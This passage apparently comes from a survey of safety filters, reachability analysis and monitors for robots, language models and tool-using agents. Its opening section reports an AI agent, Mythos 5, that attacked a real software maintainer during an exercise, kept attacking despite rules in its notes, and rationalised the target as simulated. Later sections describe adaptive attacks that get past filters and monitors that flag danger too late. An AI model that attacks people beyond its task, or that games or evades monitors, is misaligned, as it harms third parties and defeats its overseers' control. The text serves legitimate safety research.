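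A rule in the agent's own notes is much weaker. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original attack in simulation and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work. After 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, the model still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

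These experiments show a serious problem with relying on an AI to infer which failures to avoid. During the attack, Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human developer could just as easily have put there. A filter that relied on this assessment would not have classified the attack as harming a real person.

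Asking the model directly gave somewhat better answers. Mythos 5 often continued to attack in situations where it said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. But it took about four of the edits before the model gave that answer more often than not, so a monitor that asked the same question without the extra evidence would usually have missed the danger. A rule based on what the model "believes" is also hard to apply, because the model's answers and behaviour imply different beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

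AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. This is achievable in a hacking exercise, because everything the agent legitimately needs to change is inside the simulated network. It is much harder for an agent whose job is to contribute to public software, because the permitted actions must include submitting code and writing to maintainers.

A filter for that agent would have to check the code before submission, since in the worst case a maintainer accepts it immediately. But a worst-case analysis would also block an honest bug fix that might contain a serious mistake. To let the honest fix through and stop the malware, the filter has to test what the code does and whether its description is truthful, which a list of approved sites can't do.

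## How far can the computation be scaled?

The car's value function has two variables, and the one for the two aircraft has three. With 100 grid points per variable, each added variable makes the grid 100 times larger. A grid for two variables has 10,000 points, and the count rises to a million for three, 10¹² for six and 10²⁰ for ten. Engineers call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

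If each cell stores a four-byte number, a grid for five variables takes 40 gigabytes, which a large workstation can hold. Six variables take 4 terabytes and seven take 400, and the computer has to update every cell at every backward step. Exact grids are therefore practical only up to about five or six variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the limit at five and adds that engineers had reached seven only with very coarse grids, on which numerical errors quickly build up. Better hardware helps little, because a computer with a thousand times the memory can handle only one more variable at the same resolution.

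### Using the structure of the problem

The easiest remedy is to drop variables that don't matter. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, described two aircraft with three numbers instead of six. Another remedy is *decomposition*, which means splitting a system into smaller ones and solving each separately. This can be exact if the parts barely interact, but otherwise it can be dangerously wrong.

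Bansal and Tomlin give an example with one pursuer and two evaders, which together have nine variables. The usual shortcut computes a backward reachable tube for each pair of vehicles and combines the results. It wrongly counts some states as safe, because each evader could escape the pursuer if the other weren't there, but the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide.

Other methods work only for certain kinds of equations. For *affine* systems, whose rates of change are linear apart from a constant, Bansal and Tomlin cite a verification method that handles up to a billion variables. Most robots aren't affine, and linear approximations of them can make the analysis far too cautious.

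*Sum-of-squares* methods apply to systems with polynomial equations. They prove that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 4x + 5 = (x − 2)² + 1. The proof covers every state at once, without a grid. For a fourth-degree polynomial, the computer has to find a 66-by-66 matrix with 10 variables and a 5,151-by-5,151 one with 100. The resulting set is proven safe, but a low-degree polynomial may describe only a small part of the maximal safe set.

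### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, Bansal and Tomlin's method, trains a neural network to output V for any state and time. The training loss penalises violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states. It also penalises wrong values at the final time, when V equals the known margin. This second penalty rules out false solutions such as a constant function.

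On the problem with two vehicles, the network misclassified about 0.4% of the states. Training took 16 hours with three variables and 17 when Bansal and Tomlin described the same problem with six. This suggests that training time depends on how complicated the answer is, but it doesn't show that harder problems can be solved quickly, since the answer was the same both times. The largest example, in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle, had ten variables and took 25 hours. Bansal and Tomlin offer no safety guarantee and don't expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general. *ConDR* (2026) points out that such a network is exact only if it satisfies the equation everywhere, whereas training checks only a sample of states.

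*Adversarial reinforcement learning* trains a controller and a hostile disturbance against each other. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced one such method, ISAACS, in 2023. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, explain that its main weakness is that the controller, the disturbance and the value function all change at once, so each learns from a moving target. They tested ISAACS on a simulated drone, described by 13 variables, that had to pass through a gate. ISAACS classified 68% of the states as safe, but its policy succeeded from none of them. Because they developed a rival method, their comparison may not show ISAACS at its best, but it does show that a learned value function can be badly wrong.

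Feng and colleagues instead train a network backward from the final moment in short time windows, freezing each window before starting the next. They also use the fact that the best escape usually pushes each control to its limit, such as full braking or the hardest possible turn. Their largest system has 80 variables and 79 controls. Testing each control separately at its two extremes takes 158 trials per state, while testing every combination would take 2⁷⁹. The network wrongly labeled about 2% of the failing states as safe. They could measure this because the system splits into simple parts with a known solution, which probably also makes it easier to learn than most systems of that size.

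### Testing, statistics and proof

Dallas and colleagues trained a racing-car filter with eight state variables on near-miss trajectories. Nobody can compute the filter's exact safe set, so they judged their networks against a larger network. With a small network and little training, near-miss data reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%, and longer training reduced it to 8%. With a larger network, the failure rate rose from 16% for a horizon of 4.5 seconds to 36% for 6 seconds. A real car with the filter stayed on the track, but this evidence comes only from testing.

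Kim and colleagues add a statistical bound to their reachability barrier networks. For three cars with nine variables in total, they simulated three million runs to measure how far the network overestimates safety. They then subtracted a correction from V, set so that a state the network classifies as safe is safe with a probability of about 99%. At the highest decay rate they tested, 2.2% of runs failed from states the network classified as safe before the correction. None did afterward, but the corrected network wrongly classified 16% of the starting states as unsafe.

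Feng and colleagues certify their 13-variable drone in a similar way. With near certainty, at most 1% of the states in the certified set lead to failure. In the simplest version of such an argument, the number of test runs needed, all without a failure, is:

n ≈ ln(1/β) / ε

Here ε is the failure rate to rule out and β is the chance that the certificate is wrong. With β set to 10⁻¹⁰, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 2,300 runs. The formula doesn't include the number of variables, so the statistical approach avoids the curse of dimensionality. But ruling out aviation's failure rate of one in a billion would take 23 billion runs. The bound also covers only states drawn at random, and a capable planner may seek out the rare states where the system fails.

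A safety proof has to cover every state. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states where the network violates the safety conditions, retrains the network on them, and then uses an exact solver to try to prove that none remain. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) also relies on an exact solver, because training with a discounted equation does not by itself certify safety.

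*Contract2Reach* proves that its exact scheme converges to the true value function. It doesn't prove this for the neural version, which it tests on systems with up to 40 variables. It also quotes a general bound on how training errors build up. For example, if each update is wrong by at most 1 centimetre and the method's contraction factor is 0.9, the resulting policy's safety margin could be up to 1.8 metres worse than the best possible. This bound applies only if the error stays within 1 centimetre in every state.

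Another approach is to make only cautious errors. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), for example, replaces two round obstacles with one disc that covers both. This leaves the robot less room to move, but it never makes a state look safe when a collision is unavoidable.

| Method | Largest system | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grid | 5 or 6 variables | Accurate up to grid error |
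| DeepReach | 10 variables | Tested |
| Near-miss training (Dallas and colleagues) | 8 variables | Tested |
| Reachability barrier networks (Kim and colleagues) | 9 variables | Statistical, about 99% |
| Feng and colleagues, drone | 13 variables | Statistical, at least 99% |
| *Contract2Reach*, neural version | 40 variables | Tested |
| ISAACS, as run by Feng and colleagues | 80 variables | Tested, with poor results |
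| Feng and colleagues, decomposable system | 80 variables | Tested against the known solution |

### Compressing and checking ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones, shows how hard it is to verify even a small network. Its precomputed table of advisories takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. In an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then tried to prove in *Reluplex* that the networks' advisories are sensible.

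Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A proof about every possible input may therefore have to consider two cases for each unit, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, splits a unit into two cases only when it can't resolve that unit another way. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds it had calculated were often enough to resolve the rest.

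Even so, the proofs were slow. Reluplex took about 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. The property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (lower scores are better). For a single network, it took over five hours to prove that the advice is always "strong right" when an aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its proofs are strictly guaranteed to be correct.

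These properties concern one piece of advice at a time and don't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole encounter. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a finite set of values and worked backward from collisions, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Within a minute they found collisions, which also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

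Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Random testing is a poor substitute because it can easily miss collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 0.07 collisions, so most batches of that size would have contained none.

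Verifiers now handle much larger networks, at least for narrow questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems that range from ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. A typical question is whether the classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes very slightly. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The image-classifying transformers in one test have at most 76,000 parameters, because the team that proposed the test deliberately made them small. Some larger networks in the competition also contain transformers, but the questions about them let only four or five input numbers vary. The problems on safety or stability certificates for control systems have only two to six inputs, about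 as many as an exact grid can handle. These limits may move quickly, since the verifier that came second was written in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

### How far is this from an AI agent?

A filter's guarantee holds for any task policy, so nobody has to verify the agent's own network. An agent with a trillion parameters is no harder to filter than a small one, unless the monitor is also a language model. A proof about a trillion-parameter monitor would have to cover a network about 7,000 times larger than the largest in the competition.

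The number of possible actions and states is a more basic problem. ACAS Xu chooses among five turn advisories, while a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token commands. The agent's state includes every file it can change, as well as other computers and the people it deals with. A single megabyte of files can have more than 10 to the power of 2.4 million different contents. By comparison, the ten-variable grid that no computer can store has 10²⁰ cells.

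A safety filter may still be possible when the number of states is very large, because many of the differences between states are irrelevant to safety. Feng and colleagues trained a filter for small racing cars that takes an overhead image of 16,384 pixels. It prevented every collision in 50 simulated trials, while about half the runs without it ended in a crash. The filter can work because a few numbers describe the car, and the image adds only the shape of the nearby track. A few variables may also be enough to describe what matters for safety in an agent's task, as with the spending limit, but nobody has found such a description for open-ended work on a computer.

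Text-based agents also lack two properties that make the robot problems manageable. Nearby states of a car usually have similar values, so a network can learn from a sample of states, but one misplaced space in a command that deletes files can change which files are deleted. And text has no equivalent of full braking, so a method can't simplify the search by trying only the extreme actions.

The dynamics of an agent's environment are unknown too. Bak and Tran describe their aircraft with a few lines of equations, but the effect of an agent's command depends on all the software the command runs and on how people respond. An engineer can test the software in a copy of the system, but the copy can't reproduce people's responses.

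### Learning without proof, or reducing the state to a few facts

One way around these obstacles is to train a monitor on examples and accept statistical evidence. This removes the limit on the size of the state, but suitable test data is hard to obtain. By the formula above, showing that at most one approved action in a million causes harm would take 23 million approved actions with no harmful ones. Someone would have to judge the outcome of each correctly, including harms that appear months later. The test would also have to resemble real use, and its results would become less relevant if a new version of the agent proposed different actions.

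The other way is predicate abstraction, which describes the state as a set of true-or-false facts. Twenty such facts give about a million combinations, as many as the cells in the grid for two aircraft, and software can solve a problem of that size exactly. The difficulty is then ensuring that the monitor determines the facts correctly and that they are enough to predict what happens next.

Suppose the facts include "the agent has read customer data" and "the agent has sent something outside the company", and the rule is that the second must never follow the first. The agent reads the data and then writes a script that will run overnight. Neither fact shows whether the script will send the data out. If the analysis assumes that every script might do so, it blocks most programming work, but if it assumes that scripts are harmless, the proof no longer covers this case.

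Bak and Tran's rounding is also an abstraction, but an engineer can build it into the drone's software so that the network receives only rounded values. The proof then applies to the software that runs in flight, although it still assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. For an AI agent, the equivalent is an interface that allows only a small set of commands with known effects on the listed facts, such as an order form for a purchasing agent. This is the better choice when those commands are enough for the job. An agent that can write and run its own scripts needs a learned monitor for whatever the facts leave out, and the assurance for that part is only statistical.

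## What happens when a filter steers the text of a language model?

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Control engineers can treat this loop as a moving system, like the car on the road:

- The state is the text so far, or the *hidden representation*, the long list of numbers that encodes the text inside the model.
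- Each new token is one step.
- The filter acts by blocking tokens or by changing the hidden representation.
- The failure set is every text that a *classifier*, a separate network trained on labelled examples, scores as harmful.

In some ways text is easier to keep safe than a car. The filter can read the state exactly, and nobody has to write equations of motion, because the language model computes what comes next. The filter can also delete a bad sentence before anyone reads it. *RBCBF*, for example, describes a filter that goes back to a token where risk was building up and rewrites the text from there.

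*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a response that has become harmful as harmful whatever tokens follow, just as a collision stays a collision. But the failure set is harder to identify for text, because these filters have to rely on a classifier's score, whereas anyone can check whether a car has hit something.

### Blocking one token at a time

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, were the first to apply control barrier functions to the choice of the next token. Their aim was to keep a text positive in tone. The barrier function h is a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" or "neutral", whichever is larger. The filter permits a token only if:

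h(text with the token added) ≥ (1 − α) h(text so far)

If the text so far scores 0.6 and α is 0.3, the next token must keep the score at 0.42 or higher. The filter gives zero probability to tokens that would take the score below 0.42 and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Miyaoka and Inoue had Meta's Llama 3 continue the sentence "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". A plain rule, which blocks any token that would make the score negative, blocked about 210 tokens per continuation, while the barrier filter with α = 0.8 blocked 138. This advantage looks fragile, though. The follow-up paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), tested five barrier settings on 50 openings from Reddit, and only two of the settings blocked fewer tokens than the plain rule.

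The strictest setting, which never lets the score fall, blocked about 10,500 tokens per continuation, and one text ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". The classifier can also be too lenient. In the 2024 experiment, the plain rule let through a continuation that ended "The world is too great and your work is too tiny", which Miyaoka and Inoue counted as positive. They point out that the classifier was trained on whole texts but has to score fragments. For example, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" starts as an insult but ends up as a compliment. An extended version of the filter checks several tokens at a time, so it can let such sentences through.

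The hashtags suggest that text is easier to correct than the path of a car. A car that is too close to a wall can't stop in time, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will nearly always contain one that raises the classifier's score, so almost any text can still be made to pass. Looking one token ahead can be enough for this, and the filter needs to look further mainly so that the sentence makes sense.

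### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability analysis to text. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the backward reachable tube. The state z is the hidden representation of the latest token at the model's 20th layer. The margin comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, which gives the probability c that a text is offensive:

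g(z) = 0.5 − c

A margin of zero or less counts as failure. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that token to the end of the answer:

V(zₜ) = min { g(zₜ), g(zₜ₊₁), …, g(z_T) }

Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks its most probable token, so each state has only one future. They train a network to estimate V using the discounted recursion used for robots, with γ = 0.99. The discount limits how early the estimate can signal a failure. If the margin is 0.4 at every token until an insult brings it to −0.3, the discounted value is negative only within about 55 tokens of the insult. A simpler version of BRT-Align trains the network to predict the margin at the end of the answer.

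Unlike the robot's value function, the language model's doesn't include a maximum over the controller's actions. When Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful completion is "inevitable" once V reaches zero, this holds only if nobody intervenes. For the car, the same calculation would flag a driver coasting at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 500 metres away, although the car needs only 40 metres to stop. The flagged states therefore include many from which harm can still be avoided, which is why steering can work.

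The filter adds a change u to the hidden representation according to a threshold θ:

u = 0, if V(z) > θ

u = the change that gives the highest V(z + u), otherwise

The filter finds the second kind of change by sampling at random within a set radius. Like the car's least-restrictive filter, it does nothing above the threshold, and below it applies the strongest correction it can find. For two of the five models that Karnik and Bansal tested, that radius was larger than the largest hidden representation they had measured.

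If V is accurate and the filter finds a change that makes V positive, the rest of the answer will be inoffensive without further steering. But such a change may not exist within the radius, so BRT-Align lacks the working fallback that the safety theorem requires. The search also tends to pick changes whose value the network overestimates. Seo and colleagues had the same problem in their block-pulling task.

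### How well BRT-Align worked

On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of unsafe completions and passed 75.0% of safe ones. The simpler version caught 96.0% and passed 84.0%. Two earlier methods were useless as monitors on this model, because one flagged almost everything and the other almost nothing.

Because most answers are safe, passing only 75% of them could make most of the monitor's alarms false. Without a filter, about 90% of Llama2-7b's answers to the test prompts were inoffensive. If the same rates apply, the monitor would flag about 98 of the 99 offensive answers in every 1,000 and 225 of the 901 inoffensive ones, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. That would be a serious drawback if each alarm stopped the answer, but less so if it only triggered a small correction.

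The monitor's warning came an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text. In one example, a stranger approached a footballer eating in a restaurant, and the warning came before the stranger insulted him.

The table shows how steering affected the five models. The first column of figures covers only prompts that led to an offensive answer without the filter, and the other two cover all prompts.

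| Model | Offensive answers made safe | All answers safe, no filter | All answers safe, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The overall gains are smaller than expected from the first column. If steering had corrected two-thirds of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers and changed no others, about 0.6% of all its answers would have been offensive, but 1.7% were. Steering may have made some safe answers offensive. The gap may also reflect variation between training runs, since the overall figures come from a single run and the first column is an average of five.

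Some of the steered answers were clearly better. In one prompt, a patient talked about stabbing himself. The doctor in the unfiltered model's answer advised him on how to do it, while the doctor in the steered answer asked why he wanted to. Other steered answers were odd. The unfiltered model wrote one answer inviting the reader to imagine being a child who had been raped, and the steered version replaced the child with "a 5000mm snowstorm". In response to a question about whether the Holocaust was a myth, a steered model wrote that it really happened, but in sentences that barely made sense.

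All of these answers count as successes because the same classifier defined the failure set and graded the results. The figures of 54% to 85% therefore measure how often steering satisfied one classifier of offensive language. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that harm takes many other forms, such as misinformation, and say their method would work with other classifiers.

### Random choices and deliberate attacks

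Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a value function for the most probable path can miss other likely paths. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 harmful requests. None of the models produced a harmful answer when it always picked the most probable token. But adding up the probabilities of other likely continuations gave a 0.4% to 21% chance of a harmful one, depending on the model. In reachability terms, the random choice of tokens is a disturbance, and BRT-Align's value function leaves it out.

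*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter on a model's hidden representations against prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Averaged over nine standard kinds of attack, the success rate was below 1.5% on each of four models. An attack that adapted to the filter succeeded between 1.6% and 53% of the time. This fits the earlier argument that a filter's average error rate is a poor guide when someone is searching for its errors.

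On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest steering setting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to about 3%. But the model refused 77% of harmless prompts in a test for excessive caution, compared with 28% without the filter, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

### A proof for a tiny transformer

None of these experiments comes with a proof that the text will stay safe. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) proved a theorem in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* but ran no experiments. They add one token at the start of the prompt and let a controller steer its representation as it passes through the network. In their mathematical model, this is enough to keep a toxicity score below a threshold for almost every choice of the network's attention weights, if the classifier meets some mild conditions.

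Their filter allows the score to come as close to the threshold as it likes, so a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance. If h is the distance between the toxicity score and the threshold, and ε is the minimum clearance, their filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function* such as:

B(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

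B grows without limit as the clearance h falls towards its minimum ε, so a controller that keeps B finite also keeps h above ε. Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is smaller. In their example, the toxicity threshold is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and the target is 0.3. A run that starts with a clearance of 0.2 keeps at least that much, so its toxicity score never exceeds 0.3.

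The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The representation changes continuously, and the controller adjusts the first token at every instant.
- The toxicity classifier is smooth, and its score always responds to small changes in the last token.
- Steering the first token can push the last token in any direction, which an engineer has to check for the particular network.
- The run starts with more than the minimum clearance. If it starts below the target, the clearance must already be growing fast enough. If it starts above the target, the clearance may shrink, but not too fast.
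- The controller can push as hard as it needs to.

The guarantee lasts only while the system stays in the region where the second and third conditions hold. The theorem is about a continuous flow, but real language models have separate layers. "Time" in the theorem means depth in the network, so the theorem covers the calculation of a single token. The guarantee would extend to a whole answer only if the starting conditions held again at every token.

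Singh and colleagues simulated the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, in which each token is a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the toxicity score never crossed the threshold, and its median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier type of filter. Two runs still violated the minimum clearance, probably because the computer adjusted the controller in discrete steps. The new filter also intervened about 56 times as strongly as the earlier one. When the researchers added a hostile disturbance, the score crossed the threshold in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the earlier filter. Doubling the disturbance raised these figures to 65% and 78%. The researchers make no claim about deployed language models, and a simulation this small would not support one.

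### Harm that isn't in the text

A proof extended to a full-sized model would still guarantee only a classifier's score. A better classifier could recognise more kinds of harmful text, but some harms depend on facts outside the text, as with the false code review and the microwaved bowl described earlier.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adds that harm can build up over a conversation even when each reply is acceptable by itself, and that the same reply can support one person and hurt another. Including the whole conversation in the state, as Bajcsy and Fisac do, would help with the first problem, but the state would still omit any circumstances the user hadn't described.

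This also limits the value of BRT-Align's early warning. Software can check a complete answer before showing it and discard it if necessary, so a warning 7 to 10 tokens ahead mainly saves time or protects a user who reads the text as it appears. Predicting what happens after someone acts on the answer is more important, and guardrails trained on consequences, such as the one in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), are meant to do this.

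## What happens when a filter guards an AI agent that uses tools?

An agent that uses tools can cause harm with an action that looks harmless on its own. Adding a $30 item to a shopping cart is fine if the budget allows it, or if the agent can still remove something before checkout. A guard therefore has to predict what will follow an action, and its prediction depends on who it assumes will act next. *From Refusal to Recovery* describes ReGuard, which predicts what would happen if the guard took over from the agent. Other monitors predict what the agent itself will probably do, and one recent shield guards against the most harmful agent possible.

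### A guard that learns to take over

ReGuard is a small language model, with one billion parameters, trained by trial and error in simulators. Its failure set consists of outcomes such as a crash or an overspent budget. ReGuard takes a written description of the situation and scores each possible action by estimating the smallest margin before failure that the system will have from then on if the guard keeps control. If the agent's proposed action scores zero or less, ReGuard carries out the highest-scoring action instead.

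In the main test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 metres per second towards the end of a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, the model reads the car's position, heading and distances, and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car can't brake. The table shows how often each system reached the end safely when it did all the driving.

| Driver | Reached the end | Crashed or left the track |
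|---|---|---|
| Filter that receives the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer models have since overtaken them. The comparison with the filter that receives the true state is more informative, and it suggests that ReGuard did about eight percentage points worse because it worked from a text description.

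ReGuard's errors were mostly approvals of actions it should have blocked. It correctly approved 99% of the proposed actions that its fallback could have recovered from, but blocked only 56% of those that the fallback could not have recovered from. ReGuard therefore overestimates its ability to recover, and the paper offers no formal guarantee.

### Why a one-step monitor acts too late

The researchers also used ReGuard to guard three other language models while they drove the car. They compared it with a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When this monitor detected danger, it ended the simulation, but a real car travelling at 10 metres per second would keep moving after its software stopped. Ending runs this way gave the monitor the lowest failure rate, though no more runs reached the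 end than without a guard.

They then gave the one-step monitor a good fallback driver, which had learned to match the choices of the filter that had the true state. This driver reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, more often than ReGuard did, but it barely improved the success rate as a fallback for the one-step monitor.

This happens because the car travels 5 metres between decisions and its turning radius is at least 12 metres, so it can move only about 1 metre sideways in that distance. By the time the monitor predicts a crash on the next step, even an excellent driver often can't avoid it. ReGuard learned its monitor and fallback together, so it takes over while the fallback still has room to steer, and it had the highest success rate with all three models. This is the paper's most useful result because it shows that a good recovery policy can't make up for a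 monitor that predicts only one step ahead.

### Shopping carts and advice

In the shopping test, the guard had to bring a cart of up to ten items below a $50 budget, and could remove at most five items before checkout. The guard cannot succeed if the cart would cost more than $50 even without its five most expensive items. ReGuard brought seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, and the small model ReGuard was built from managed five. In one example, a larger Llama model used all its removals on the wrong items and left expensive ones in the cart.

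Eight carts are too few to show much. A few lines of code that always remove the most expensive item would also save every cart that can be saved. But the test shows that the training method works on a web page as well as on a road.

A third experiment tested whether a guard can keep someone safe through advice alone. Another language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could only send it a sentence before each move. ReGuard gave advice when the driver's intended move looked dangerous, which happened on 62% of steps. The advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. A more stubborn driver did the opposite of what it was told unless the advice sounded urgent, and its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

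When ReGuard and the untrained model each gave advice at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded in 84.9% of runs with ReGuard and 82.4% with the untrained model. The gap was wider with the stubborn driver, at 53.3% against 42.9%. These figures measure persuasion more than foresight, because the researchers included the correct move in ReGuard's prompt. The researchers also wrote in the prompt that the stubborn driver needed to hear urgency, and ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote the move in capital letters. Its training rewarded only the driver's safety, so a false warning would have received the same reward as an honest one if the driver obeyed it. An adviser for real people would need a separate check on honesty.

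All three tests depended on a simulator that shows what happens after each action. The researchers acknowledge that many jobs for agents have no reliable simulator. Nobody can easily simulate how a client will respond to an email, for example.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Records of past runs can take the place of a simulator. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns from such records in three steps:

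- An expert chooses a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.
- Software counts how often each combination of facts follows another in the records. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.
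- During a run, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

In a test on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, the monitor warned of every violation in seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives when its threshold θ was 0.3. The earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before a car failed to stop for a yellow light. The latest came a hundredth of a second before a violation, too late to be useful. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

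They also tested it on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a description of the risk to its prompt and let it try again.

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
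| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent prevented 94% of the unsafe runs, but at least 87% of all runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warning the agent prevented 65% of the unsafe runs and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Warning is the better choice when mistakes do little harm, but one run in seven was still unsafe, so it is a poor choice when a single mistake would be disastrous.

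Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that certifying the household predictions to within 10 percentage points would take at least 530 runs. The results are therefore evidence that the method is useful, but they don't guarantee that its predictions are accurate.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar method to office tasks. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 20 violations.

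The type of task may explain most of the monitor's success. Across the 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication tasks, 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks and 6 of the 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor. The labels are also crude, because sending an email after reading sensitive data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the data from the message.

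Monitors of this kind predict how an agent tends to behave. As with BRT-Align, an agent in a flagged state may still be able to avoid failure by changing course. The predictions may also be wrong for a new agent with different habits, or for the same agent once the monitor starts to intervene. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that records made without a filter can't always be used to predict how an agent will perform with one, because the agent may propose a different action after being blocked.

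### Do the predictions themselves make agents safer?

A language model can also predict consequences directly, without a simulator or a Markov chain. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that does this for agents that operate a computer, and reports that the guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written safety policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the predictions caused the improvement in safety.

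Four agents were tested on office workflows and household tasks. When a predictor could block their actions, all four followed the office rules more closely, by about 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household ones. In separate tests on recorded runs, several predictors missed many more dangers when predicting further ahead.

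When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of one agent's predictions with irrelevant material, its safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90, but task completion fell to 14. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence of foresight unless the agent also completes its tasks.

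### A certificate for any agent

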